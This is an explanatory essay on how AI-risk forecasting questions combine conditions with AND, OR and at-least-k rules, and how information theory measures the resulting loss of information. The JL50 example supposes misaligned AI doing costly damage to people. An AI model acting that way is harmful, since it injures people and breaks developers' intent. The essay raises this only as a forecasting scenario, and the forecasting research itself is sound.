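# AND and OR conditions in AI risk indicator questions: how bundled criteria lose information

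## How a worry about AI becomes a yes-or-no question

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly care about outcomes that are decades away, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Nobody can check a forecast of that in time to act on it, so forecasters ask about nearer events that should change their estimate of the later, larger outcome. A question about one of these nearer events is an *indicator question*, and the question about the later outcome is the *ultimate question*.

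Suppose, for example, that the ultimate question is whether climate change will kill or displace more than 2 billion people by 2100. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) suggest the average global temperature in 2040 as an indicator. It won't settle the question, but it will give forecasters some evidence sixty years early. An indicator only has to be more common in worlds where the later outcome will happen, and it doesn't have to cause that outcome.

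*Operationalization* turns a loose statement into a question that people can settle without dispute. For example, two honest people in 2030 could disagree about whether there had been "major progress in interpretability by 2030", where interpretability means research that explains an AI system's behavior by looking at its inner workings. Operationalizing the statement produces *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide between yes and no. Each separate requirement in those rules is a *condition*. Even the ultimate question, whether AI will cause human extinction, needs such criteria. McCaslin and colleagues defined extinction as a world population below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. AI companies and regulators do similar work when they write capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards.

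### AND, OR and at-least-k

A question with more than one condition needs a rule for combining them. *Conditional Trees*, a paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses all the common rules. The institute's researchers interviewed 24 people about which events would change their minds on extinction from AI, and wrote 75 questions from the answers.

A *conjunctive question* joins its conditions with AND, so the answer is yes only if all of them hold. One expert worried that an extinction-level virus might be physically possible and that small groups might get the technology to make it. In question CQ30, a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists judges both concerns. For a yes, at least 60% of the panel must agree by 2030 that people can create such a pathogen, or probably will be able to within 70 years. At least 30% must also agree that someone could probably do it in that time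 for less than $5 million.

A *disjunctive question* joins its conditions with OR, so any one of them is enough for a yes. Question CX30 concerns people losing control over an important part of their lives to automated administration. It lists five ways this could happen by 2030. For example, AI systems might freeze the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year, or keep 5% of a liberal democracy's voting-age citizens out of a national election.

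An *at-least-k question* falls between an AND question and an OR question, and gets a yes if at least k of its n conditions hold. NG26 gets a yes if at least two of these three conditions are met by 2026: AI alone generates three review articles in reasonably well-cited journals, AI alone writes three commercial apps, and more than 70% of leading mechanical engineering authors say in a survey that they could not do their current research without AI.

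Three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations of answers. AND gives a yes for one of them, OR for seven, and at-least-two for four. The choice of rule therefore matters as much as the choice of conditions, and the rule can change between the interview and the final text. For a question called HN50, the expert named two dangers joined by OR: someone uses AI to breach the security of a weapons system, or someone uses AI to create a plausible pandemic virus or something equally destructive. The final criteria require a cyberattack part AND a weapon-creation part. If AI helped somebody build a pandemic virus but there were no cyberattacks, the answer would be yes under the expert's version and no under the final criteria.

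Writers also put OR conditions inside AND conditions. One question about an economic boom that leaves people miserable is answered yes only if at least one of two growth measures is met, AND at least two surveys show a collapse in wellbeing, AND at least one of four social ills, such as suicide or homicide, is above a set rate.

### PV50, from prompt to criteria

The question labelled PV50 illustrates this process. The expert's prompt had two parts. The first was that the biggest AI accident so far kills more than 100 people or does more than $1 billion of economic damage. The second was that specific people such as Chris Olah and Paul Christiano think mechanistic interpretability of the largest models is not solvable with current technology. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a network's neurons and circuits. Olah helped to found the field, and Christiano is a well-known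 researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The expert presumably reasoned that an accident would show the systems to be dangerous, and that the specialists' pessimism would mean nobody could look inside and fix them.

The final criteria keep the AND and fill in the rest:

1. Before 2050, an AI system causes at least 100 deaths, OR more than $1 billion of economic damage within a year, and later analyses cannot put the incident down entirely to human error or malice.
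2. By 2050, Olah believes that full and reliable mechanistic interpretability of the largest models of the day will not be tractable by 2060. If need be, a panel of alignment experts names the field's most respected figure in Olah's place.

Some changes, like the dates and the stand-in for Olah, are administrative, but others alter the meaning. Christiano is no longer named. The prompt was about current technology, while the criteria require a prediction about 2060, so a researcher who thought today's tools hopeless but expected better ones within ten years would satisfy the prompt and fail the criteria. The phrase "full and reliable" makes the criteria easier to meet, because it is easier to be pessimistic about a higher bar. The one-year window and the clause about human error both come after the economic damage, so a strict reader could question whether they also apply to the deaths.

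In symbols, with D for the deaths, E for the economic damage, H for "entirely human error or malice" and B for the belief about interpretability, the most natural reading of PV50 is

(D or E) and (not H) and B.

A yes means that there was a serious accident, people were not wholly to blame, and Olah, the leading specialist, is pessimistic. A no is much less informative. It could mean that no accident happened, whether or not Olah had lost hope in the whole field, or that several happened but Olah was optimistic. A forecaster would want to react differently to each of these futures.

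There is already some evidence on the second condition. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on December 3 that the interpretability team at Anthropic, the AI company Olah co-founded, had moved much of its effort from a long-term agenda of fully understanding neural networks to work that could improve safety sooner. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was making a similar shift, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. These shifts are weak evidence that full interpretability is out of reach, because much of Lindsey's explanation is that present-day safety work has become urgent, and a team can postpone a goal without thinking it unreachable. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now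 understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the outlook may be far better than the field had feared.

None of this records what Olah expects for 2060. Even if it did, and the forecast were bleak, PV50 would still be on track for a "no" until an accident occurred.

### Why writers add conditions

Writers usually add a condition to a question to fix a real problem. *How to write good AI forecasting questions + Question Database*, a post in the series *AI Forecasting Infrastructure* by Terraform and Goldhaber, lists six such problems, each a way that a question about AI can fail to capture what it was meant to ask.

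| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A key term has several meanings | "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) |
| Underspecification | The criteria give no ruling for some possible outcomes | Speech software beats people at transcribing staff meetings and loses to them in most other settings |
| Spurious resolution | An event fits the wording and misses the point | A battleship runs over a fishing boat by accident, which counts as a deadly incident in the South China Sea |
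| Trivial pathways | An unrelated cause drives most of the uncertainty | Hardly anyone competent bothers to build an agent that plays the game Angry Birds |
| Failed parameter tuning | A threshold makes the answer close to certain | Will the world invest less than $100 trillion in AI research in 2021? |
| Bad incentives | The best-scoring answer differs from the forecaster's real belief | Will the world end in 2024? Nobody could collect on a correct yes |

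The most common justification for adding another AND condition is that it prevents spurious resolution. The South China Sea question could have required a clash between armed forces, which would have excluded the battleship. Similarly, without PV50's clause about human error, an engineer who deliberately used an AI system to wreck a factory could trigger a yes. The catalogue borrows its ideal for an indicator from the governance researcher Allan Dafoe. If E is the important event and Y is a yes on the indicator, then P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) should both be close to 1, which statisticians would call high sensitivity and high specificity. An extra AND condition can only turn yes answers into noes. This improves the indicator if all the lost yes answers were spurious, but some of them may have been real warnings.

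Writers also add conditions because the expert's scenario had several parts and each part seemed to matter. For a question called JL50, the expert imagined misaligned AI doing costly damage while nobody had good ideas for a remedy and politicians took little interest. The writers could define the damage directly, as an event that kills at least 200 people or costs at least $2 billion. The lack of good ideas was harder to define, so they replaced it with a second event of the same size at least two years after the first, presumably because a remedy would have prevented a repeat. This is a clever substitute, but it means the answer to JL50 can't be yes until a second disaster, even though the expert would have noticed the problem after the first.

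The remaining motive is fear of disputes. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system in which AI agents write forecasting questions, and their instructions to the agents spell out what human question writers usually do by habit. An agent first drafts a proto-question, whose general thrust is clear but whose wording is too loose to settle. Another agent then defines every relevant term. If the question is whether two presidents will meet, the criteria have to say what counts as a meeting. Where the main term resists definition, the instructions suggest a narrower proxy: instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, ask whether either will fire more than 10 missiles at the other within 24 hours. "Missile" is much easier to define than "war". (A blockade with no missiles would get a no.)

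Even with this care, some questions have to be annulled. Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose staff check questions by hand, has historically annulled about 8% of them, and Bosse and colleagues estimate about 4% for their own system. Precise criteria can even cause the problem. A human checker reviewed 100 of the system's questions and found three that should be annulled. In two of these, the criteria accepted only certain sources, and those sources never published the figure.

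Question writers can use ORs or a judge instead of adding more ANDs. One question in the catalogue was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021, and ORs made it more robust. The answer would be yes if there was a credible report of that score on one particular test, or if an expert council judged that a competent lab could very probably reach it or that a network had done something equally impressive on another test. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, relies on a similar "resolution council", which gives its best judgment where no written rule would work. PV50 does something similar when it defers to Olah. The drawback is that forecasters must predict the judge's decision as well as events in the world.

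The institute's writers knew that conditions have drawbacks. They aimed to keep as much of the expert's intention as possible while making the question resolvable, and to make it informative by adjusting thresholds or removing elements that pushed the answer too close to a certain yes or no. Their template also included prompts to consider false yeses, false noes and the mental load on forecasters. The final set still contains long conjunctions, even though the writers had explicit instructions to prune.

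### Rigor against relevance

These pressures come from what Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call the rigor-relevance trade-off. A question is rigorous if people can settle it objectively and soon, and relevant if it bears on what decision-makers care about. The most relevant questions about existential risk may take decades to settle, while those that settle quickly are often of doubtful relevance. Business forecasters face the same trade-off. According to Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights*, a company wants to know about "market conditions", but a forecaster can answer what the average US tariff on Chinese imports will be on a given date.

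Karger and colleagues don't expect any single question to be both easy to settle and clearly relevant. They recommend a portfolio in which some questions are easy to settle and others are harder to settle but more relevant, along with clusters of early-warning signs that each track the long-run outcome without duplicating one another. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) argues that AI is an awkward subject for forecasting because precise definitions take a great deal of work, and that a few overlapping questions can capture a fuzzy concept better than one imperfect question.

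A question that joins several conditions with AND is meant to be both rigorous and relevant. Each condition can be checked, and together they resemble the outcome people fear. But a good indicator also needs a fair chance of happening. Karger and colleagues compare a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo with naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that kill a few people. The attack would raise the risk of nuclear extinction dramatically, but they put its probability below 1 in 100,000. The skirmishes would barely change the risk, and have a probability of perhaps 1% to 10%. They advise choosing indicators between these extremes. Each added AND condition moves a question closer to the Tokyo example, because it may make a yes more alarming but makes it less likely, or at best leaves its probability unchanged.

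A forecaster can work out the answer to PV50 from the answers to its parts, but cannot work out how each part turned out from a no to PV50. A bundled answer therefore never gives a forecaster more information than the full set of separate answers would, and the question is when it gives less, and how much less. It may be more or less useful than the answer to a single part. If the danger lies only in the combination, and forecasters are willing to answer just one question, PV50 could easily be more useful than a question about the accident or the pessimism alone.

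## Measuring how much an answer would tell us

Comparing a bundled question with its parts requires a measure of information. The standard measure comes from information theory and starts with how unsure a forecaster is about the ultimate question, U, before learning any answers.

### Entropy and the value of information

Suppose a forecaster gives U a probability of p. The *entropy* of U, in bits, is

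H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the probability of a yes is p, log₂(1/p) measures how surprising a yes would be, and entropy is the average surprise over both outcomes. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, the most any yes-or-no event can have. An event with a 10% chance has 0.47 bits, and one with a 0.1% chance has only 0.011, because a forecaster who is 99.9% sure it won't happen will seldom be surprised. At 0% or 100%, the entropy is zero.

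Now add an indicator question with a probability q of a yes. A yes would move the forecaster from p to p₁, and a no would move them to p₀. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the size of a move from p to a new probability p′:

KL(p′ ‖ p) = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)]

This is zero if the forecaster stays put and positive otherwise. It is also what the forecaster, having updated, would expect to gain by reporting p′ instead of p under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores people on the log of the probability they gave to whatever happened. The *value of information* (VOI) is the average size of the two moves, weighted by how likely each answer is:

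VOI = q KL(p₁ ‖ p) + (1 − q) KL(p₀ ‖ p)

This turns out to be the same thing as *mutual information*, a standard measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other. Write u for either outcome of U and a for either answer to the question. Then, summing over all four combinations,

VOI = Σ P(a) P(u | a) log₂[P(u | a)/P(u)] = Σ P(u, a) log₂[P(u, a)/(P(u) P(a))]

because P(a) P(u | a) is just P(u, a), the probability of getting both. The last expression is the definition of mutual information. It compares the joint probabilities with what they would be if U and the question had nothing to do with each other, in which case every logarithm is zero.

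There is a third form, which is often the easiest to calculate:

VOI = H(p) − [q H(p₁) + (1 − q) H(p₀)]

So VOI is also the expected fall in entropy. This holds only if q p₁ + (1 − q) p₀ = p, meaning that the forecaster's probability after learning the answer will, on average, equal their current one. If they expected the answer to raise their probability on average, they should already have raised it.

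The word "expected" matters because a single answer can leave a forecaster less certain than before. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candidate whose chance of winning falls from 90% to 50% after a scandal. The KL divergence is 0.74 bits, which seems right for such big news, but entropy rises by 0.53 bits. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues mistakenly equate the KL divergence after a yes with the fall in entropy after a yes. The two are equal only when averaged over both answers, but the mistake doesn't affect the VOI figures.

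VOI can't be larger than H(p), since no answer can remove more uncertainty than there is. *Percent of maximum* (POM) is therefore VOI divided by H(p), and a question with a POM of 100% would settle U. POM lets us compare people who start from very different probabilities. It also doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm, which helps because people mix up the bases. The code in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* uses base 10 but labels the result as bits, which makes every VOI about 3.3 times too small.

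### One forecaster's answer in full

The conditional trees study put CX30, the question about people losing control over their lives to automated administration, to a group of *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions. One of them gave these three numbers:

- P(U) = 0.1%, the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100
- P(yes) = 0.5%, the chance that CX30 gets a yes by 2030
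- P(U given yes) = 10%

The probability of extinction after a no follows from the other three:

p₀ = (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.10) / 0.995 ≈ 0.0503%

The rest is arithmetic.

| Answer | Chance | New P(U) | KL divergence (bits) | Contribution to VOI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5% | 10% | 0.529 | 0.00264 |
| No | 99.5% | 0.0503% | 0.00022 | 0.00022 |
| Total | | | | 0.00286 |

The entropy of U at 0.1% is 0.01141 bits, so the POM is 0.00286/0.01141, or 25.1%. McCaslin and colleagues report 25%.

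The forecaster expects a no in 2030, which would cut the estimate from 0.1% to about 0.05%. More than nine-tenths of the VOI comes from the 1-in-200 chance of a yes, so the forecaster probably won't be a quarter of the way to knowing the answer by then.

The figure is also very sensitive to the third number, which is the hardest to judge. If the forecaster had said 1% instead of 10%, which would still be a tenfold increase in risk, the POM would have been 0.9%. At 20%, it would have been 68%. The forecaster's judgment did change. In an earlier round, with about a minute per question, the same person's answers on CX30 gave a POM of 1.8%, although the question was worded the same way.

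### Two limits

A forecaster's numbers have to fit together. P(U) includes every route to extinction, with or without a yes on the indicator, so it must be at least P(yes) × P(U given yes). Rearranging gives the first limit:

P(U given yes) ≤ P(U) / P(yes)

In the worked example, the ceiling is 0.1%/0.5% = 20%. A forecaster at the ceiling believes that extinction can happen only if the answer to CX30 is yes. McCaslin and colleagues checked for this limit in their survey and asked people to revise answers that exceeded it. They also give the example of a hypothetical forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million. That forecaster can assign at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise the estimate to 0.1%.

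The second limit comes from the symmetry of mutual information. The answer to the indicator reduces uncertainty about U by exactly as much as learning U would reduce uncertainty about the indicator. It can't reduce uncertainty about the indicator by more than there was, so

VOI ≤ H(q)

Put simply, a forecaster can't learn much from an answer they could already predict. It follows that POM can't exceed H(q)/H(p).

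The question with a 0.5% chance of a yes reached 25% because this forecaster thought extinction was five times less likely than a yes. The question's entropy is only 0.045 bits, but that is four times the entropy of U for this forecaster. Someone who puts extinction at 20% has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it, so the second limit caps the same question at 6.3% of maximum. But even if a yes made extinction certain, this person would get a POM of only 1.6%, because almost all of the danger they foresee lies in worlds where the answer is no. Questions with an unlikely yes can therefore look excellent to people who think the risk is tiny and nearly useless to people who think it is large, without either group making a mistake.

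### Why relative risk is not enough

*Relative risk* is P(U given yes) divided by P(U), the factor by which a yes multiplies the forecaster's estimate, and it is 100 in the worked example. It is a natural way to describe an alarming event, but it doesn't measure how likely the event is. Under the first limit, relative risk can't exceed 1/P(yes), so an event with a 50% chance can at most double the estimate, and only an event with a chance of 1% or less can multiply it by 100.

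Karger and colleagues' comparison between a nuclear attack on Tokyo and minor naval skirmishes is a good test. P(U) is 1% throughout the table below. The chances of the attack and the skirmish roughly follow theirs, and all the other numbers are invented.

| Indicator | P(yes) | P(U given yes) | Relative risk | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on Tokyo | 0.001% | 50% | 50 | 0.03% |
| Deadly naval skirmish | 5% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 0.005% |
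| Serious, uncommon warning | 1% | 20% | 20 | 8.0% |
| Mild, common warning | 30% | 2% | 2 | 3.5% |

The attack has the highest relative risk but almost no VOI. Making it more alarming wouldn't raise its VOI much, because the second limit caps any question about an event this unlikely at about 0.2% of the maximum. The mild warning only doubles the estimate, but its VOI is more than a hundred times that of the attack.

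When the relative risk is 1, VOI is zero however likely the event is. The data accompanying the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, code from a project that paired AI skeptics with worried experts, include an example. A skeptic with the alias Eve considered a question whose answer would be yes only if AI played a part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 and a security breach killed or injured at least 100 people. Eve gave this a 15% chance, but put the risk from AI at 3% both before and after a yes.

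Other sensible ways of combining likelihood with impact can produce a different ranking from POM. For example, the mild warning ranks above the serious one if we measure the average change in P(U), which is 0.6 percentage points against 0.38. KL divergence puts more weight on rare, large moves, especially when p is close to zero. That preference seems reasonable for extinction, but it is a choice that comes from the logarithmic scoring rule.

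### Narrowing a disagreement

VOI concerns one person's beliefs. When two people disagree about U, they might each learn a lot from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before. The *value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much an answer should reduce their disagreement.

McCaslin and colleagues measure two people's initial disagreement using KL divergence, which here means how much each person would gain by adopting the other's probability if the other were right. They do the same for the probabilities the two would hold after a yes and after a no, then average the results, weighted by the chance of each answer. Since the two people may also disagree about the chance of a yes, the weights use the geometric mean of their odds. VOD is the initial disagreement minus this expected disagreement, so a negative VOD means the answer is expected to increase their disagreement.

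For example, a worried forecaster might put the risk at 20% and a skeptic at 1%. The worried forecaster gives the indicator a 50% chance, and would move to 30% after a yes and 10% after a no. The skeptic gives it a 10% chance, and would move to 5% after a yes and about 0.6% after a no. The geometric mean of their odds on the indicator, 1:1 and 1:9, is 1:3, or a 25% chance of a yes. The gap between their risk estimates is now 19 percentage points, and would be 25 points after a yes and 9.4 after a no. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the average gap would be 13.3 points. This is a 30% reduction in percentage points, or 44% if calculated with KL divergence.

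All of this narrowing comes from the disagreement about the indicator. If both sides had given it the same chance of a yes, each would expect its forecast to stay the same on average, and the expected gap could not shrink. The KL version has the same property. To help settle an argument, a question should therefore be one on which the two sides make different predictions. The question that is most informative for each side separately may not meet that condition.

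Questions whose answers would resolve much of the disagreement about AI risk are hard to find. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, answering one of the best questions that would settle by 2030 is expected to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant, or about 5%. The institute suspects that such questions will always be rare in large disagreements, because people who knew of a single question that would mostly resolve their dispute would already disagree less.

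### Beliefs, bits and decisions

All these measures take the forecaster's conditional beliefs as given. If the forecaster is wrong about what a yes would imply, the VOI will be wrong too, and the error won't show up in the calculation.

Some versions don't require the beliefs to be consistent. The Forecasting Research Institute's software package *voivod* has one function for people who give three numbers, as in the worked example, and another for people who also state P(U given no). With four numbers, the answers may imply a different P(U) from the one the forecaster began with. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes an expert who starts at 10%, thinks through an indicator, and ends up with answers that imply 13%. The post keeps such inconsistencies and treats them as a sign that the indicator was informative. But suppose the expert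 said 13% after either a yes or a no. The formula would give the question a POM of 1.4%, even though only thinking about it was useful and learning the answer would not change the forecast.

Forecasters may also be unable to tell in advance what will sway them. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) tested this on language models. For 59 college basketball games, a model read the scouting reports and predicted which factual questions its forecasts would depend on. The researchers then had it forecast each game nine times and compared the forecasts in pairs to find the points on which they differed. The predicted points matched the actual ones less often than a random shuffle would have. People may be better at this than these models, so the result is only a caution.

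Checking a VOI against events is difficult because only one answer arrives, so nobody sees what the forecaster would have believed after the other. Dai and colleagues get around this by averaging over many questions. They had eight language models write indicators for 293 questions on a prediction market, and measured how far the market price moved when each indicator was settled. The best model's indicators were worth 0.016 bits on average, against 0.007 for a moment picked at random. An answer is worth less when people already know most of what it would tell them. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, the arrest of two suspects raised the market's estimate that any would be returned by the end of the year from about 24% to 43%. An indicator that required only an arrest scored 0.135 bits. Another also required formal charges, which came four days later, and it scored 0.002 because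 traders had already reacted to the arrests.

A more basic objection is that a single probability may be the wrong starting point. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares AI risk to a die on which one face certainly has a star, two have none, and three are unknown. The chance of a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Forecasters this uncertain could give a range for P(U given yes), but the resulting range for POM may be too wide to rank anything. In the worked example, raising P(U given yes) from 1% to 20% raised POM from 0.9% to 68%.

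The number of bits an answer provides doesn't measure how useful it is for making a decision. Decision analysts use "value of information" to mean how much better a decision would turn out, in money, health or whatever is at stake, and the software package *voi*, by Jackson and Heath, calculates this. An answer has value in this sense only if it could change what somebody does. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would fully prevent a loss of 30 units if U were on its way, so that it is worth taking once P(U) passes 3.3%. The mild warning in the table above moves P(U) from 1% to 2% at most. Asking about it has a POM of 3.5% but is worth nothing to this decision-maker, who would do the same after either answer. Asking about the attack on Tokyo has a POM of only 0.03% but is worth slightly more than nothing, because a yes would justify the precaution if there were still time to take it.

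## What happens when conditions are joined with AND

Suppose a forecaster considers 1,000 possible futures equally likely. The ultimate outcome U happens in 100 of them, so P(U) is 10%. We call those 100 futures dangerous and the other 900 safe. An indicator appears in 60% of the dangerous futures and 20% of the safe ones, which gives 60 + 180 = 240 futures with a yes. A quarter of these are dangerous, so a yes raises P(U) from 10% to 25%. Of the 760 futures with a no, 40 are dangerous, so a no lowers P(U) to 5.3%. The question's POM is 10.3%.

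Suppose a question requires a second, equally good indicator as well as the first. We assume the two are independent given U, meaning that once we know whether a future is dangerous, knowing the first indicator doesn't help us predict the second. Of the 60 dangerous futures with the first indicator, 60% also have the second, which leaves 36. Of the 180 safe ones, 20% do, which also leaves 36. Half of the 72 yes answers are therefore in dangerous futures, so a yes raises P(U) to 50%. The other 928 futures include 64 dangerous ones, so a no lowers P(U) only to 6.9%. The POM rises to 13.0%, because the much stronger yes slightly more than makes up for being rarer and for the weaker no.

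In general, let s₁ and s₂ be the two sensitivities, and let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of safe futures in which each indicator appears (one minus the specificity). For the AND question,

s = s₁ s₂ and f = f₁ f₂

odds of U after a yes = odds before × (s₁/f₁) × (s₂/f₂)

In the example, the odds of a dangerous future start at 1:9 and each indicator triples them, so a yes to both brings them to 1:1. A yes therefore becomes more alarming whenever the added condition is more common in dangerous futures than in safe ones. A no becomes less reassuring if the futures that the added condition moves from yes to no are more likely to be dangerous, on average, than those already in the no group. In the example, the second indicator moved 168 futures into the no group, and 14.3% of them were dangerous, compared with 5.3% of those already there.

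The gain doesn't last if we keep adding conditions. The next table shows the results of joining up to four indicators of the same quality, still independent given U.

| Conditions joined with AND | P(yes) | P(U) after yes | P(U) after no | POM of the AND question | POM of the separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 25% | 5.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 50% | 6.9% | 13.0% | 19.6% |
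| 3 | 2.9% | 75% | 8.1% | 11.2% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 90% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 35.5% |

A yes to the four-part question would make the outcome 90% likely, but the answer would be yes in only about 14 futures out of 1,000, and a no would barely change the forecast. Asking about any one of the four indicators alone would be more informative.

### The data processing inequality

The last column of the table is never lower than the one beside it, whatever numbers are chosen. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. In *Lecture 4*, notes for a course at Duke University, Xie summarizes the theorem as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The theorem applies here because combining answers into a single yes or no is a manipulation of the data.

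The proof is short. Call the two separate answers A and B, and the bundled answer Z. Write I(U; Z) for the mutual information between U and Z, which is the VOI of the bundled question. We can count the information in all three answers in two orders, starting either with Z or with the pair:

I(U; Z) + I(U; A, B | Z) = I(U; A, B) + I(U; Z | A, B)

A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The last term is zero, because anyone who knows A and B can work out Z. Rearranging,

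I(U; A, B) = I(U; Z) + I(U; A, B | Z)

The final term measures how much more someone who knows only the bundled answer would learn from the separate answers. It can't be negative, so the bundled answer can't be more informative than the separate ones.

The proof also shows that an AND question loses information only when the answer is no. After a yes, the forecaster knows that every condition held, so the separate answers would add nothing. With two equal indicators, 592 of the 928 noes are futures in which neither indicator appeared, and P(U) in those is 2.7%. In the other 336, exactly one appeared, and P(U) is 14.3%, above the forecaster's initial 10%. A forecaster who hears only "no" has to use 6.9% for both groups, and so in a third of all futures will become less worried when they should have become more worried.

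Something similar appears in real forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters for the risk of extinction under different combinations of answers. Two of the events were CQ30, the expert panel's judgment that an extinction-level virus is feasible and cheap, and CX50, in which AI unintentionally kills more than a million people and experts think the world's response has not noticeably reduced the danger. On average, the group gave a 2.8% chance that both would happen, in which case their risk estimate would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%. If neither happened, the estimate would fall by about half. But if they could learn only whether both had happened, their averages imply that a no would lower the estimate to 0.79%, a fall of about a sixth.

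### Joining a strong indicator to a weak one

The two equal indicators were a favorable case for AND. Suppose instead that a writer starts with a strong indicator, which appears in 60% of dangerous futures and 10% of safe ones, and adds a weak one, which appears in 40% of dangerous futures and 30% of safe ones. The weak indicator is still evidence of danger, and the two are again independent given U.

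| Question | P(yes) | P(U) after yes | P(U) after no | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong indicator alone | 15% | 40% | 4.7% | 19.3% |
| Weak indicator alone | 31% | 12.9% | 8.7% | 0.6% |
| Strong AND weak | 5.1% | 47% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| Strong AND irrelevant | 4.5% | 40% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

Adding the weak condition raises P(U) after a yes only from 40% to 47%, and it removes about two-thirds of the yes answers. Most of the dangerous futures that the strong indicator would have caught now get a no, and the POM falls from 19.3% to 7.7%. Asking about the two indicators separately would have given 19.8%, slightly more than asking about the strong one alone.

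The last row joins the strong indicator to a condition that is unrelated to the danger and holds in 30% of futures of either kind. An administrative detail can unintentionally have the same effect. For example, the criteria might accept a figure only from one annual report, which may not print it. A yes still multiplies the risk by four, so the problem doesn't show in the relative risk, but the POM falls from 19.3% to 4.6%.

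The yes answers originally contributed 14.4 of the 19.3 percentage points. They now contribute 4.3, because they are only 30% as common. The contribution from no answers falls by a larger proportion, from 5.0 points to 0.3, because a no used to mean that the strong indicator was absent and now usually means that the irrelevant condition failed. In general, an irrelevant condition that holds with probability r leaves at most a fraction r of the original information. If we also knew whether the irrelevant condition held, we would learn the strong indicator's answer a fraction r of the time and nothing otherwise. By the data processing inequality, the bundled answer alone can't give more information than that.

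### When AND loses nothing

Engineers face a version of this problem when a receiver must reduce a noisy signal to a small number of levels. *Quantization of Binary-Input Discrete Memoryless Channels* (Kurkoski and Yagi, 2011) gives a general method for choosing those levels when the sender has only two possible messages. In our case the two messages are "dangerous" and "safe", and the receiver must reduce one combination of answers to a yes or a no.

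Ranking the combinations by *likelihood ratio*, each one's frequency in dangerous futures divided by its frequency in safe ones, identifies the most informative single yes-or-no question. Its answer is yes for every combination above some point in the ranking and no for every combination below it. If two combinations have the same ratio, merging them loses no information about whether the future is dangerous.

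For the two equal indicators, the ratio is 9 when both appear, 1.5 when exactly one does, and 0.25 when neither does. A yes-or-no question can divide these cases in only two places, between 9 and 1.5 (AND) or between 1.5 and 0.25 (OR). OR does slightly better here, with 13.6%. For the strong and weak pair, the ratios are 8 for both, 5.1 for the strong indicator alone, 0.59 for the weak one alone, and 0.38 for neither. The largest gap is between 5.1 and 0.59, so the best yes-or-no question about this pair asks only whether the strong indicator appears and ignores the weak one. AND divides the cases between 8 and 5.1, so the strong indicator alone counts as a no even though it has the second-highest ratio.

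An AND question therefore gives as much information about U as the separate answers when every combination of answers that produces a no has the same likelihood ratio, and so the same P(U).

This happens if each condition is *necessary* for U. Suppose that each of two conditions holds in every dangerous future and in 40% of safe ones. If either fails, U can't happen, so it doesn't matter which one failed. One condition alone has a POM of 25.9%. Joining the two with AND gives 49.2%, the same as the separate answers. AND still keeps most of the information when the conditions are nearly necessary. If each holds in 90% of dangerous futures instead of all of them, one condition alone has a POM of 15.4%, AND gives 27.3%, and the separate answers give 29.4%.

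Conditions like these are harder to find than they might seem. AI can cause extinction only if some AI system is capable of it. But if a question has a 2050 deadline, the condition becomes that such a system exists by 2050, and extinction by 2100 doesn't require that. Most of the events in the conditional trees questions, such as accidents with a particular death toll, are symptoms of danger, and a dangerous future could occur without them.

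AND also loses nothing when the danger comes only from the combination. Suppose two conditions are independent and each has a 30% chance. P(U) is 60% if both hold and about 5.1% if only one or neither does, so the overall risk is still 10%. Asking about one condition alone has a POM of 8.8%, while the AND question and the separate answers both have 25.3%. This is the most charitable reading of PV50, the question about an AI accident and pessimism over interpretability. PV50 should appeal to anyone who thinks that neither is worrying without the other, but someone who thinks that a serious accident is bad news in any case should want a separate answer about the accident.

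An added condition also does little harm if it nearly always holds when the rest of the question does. If we add a condition to the strong indicator that holds 95% of the time when the indicator appears, in safe and dangerous futures alike, the POM falls only from 19.3% to 18.0%, even if the condition is rare when the indicator doesn't appear. The POM doesn't change at all if the rest of the question implies the added condition. For example, if AI kills at least 1,000 people in one event, it has also killed at least 100, so a question that requires both is the same as the question about 1,000. A separate answer about the lower threshold could still be useful, since a forecaster might well react to an accident that killed 300.

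### Conditions that go together

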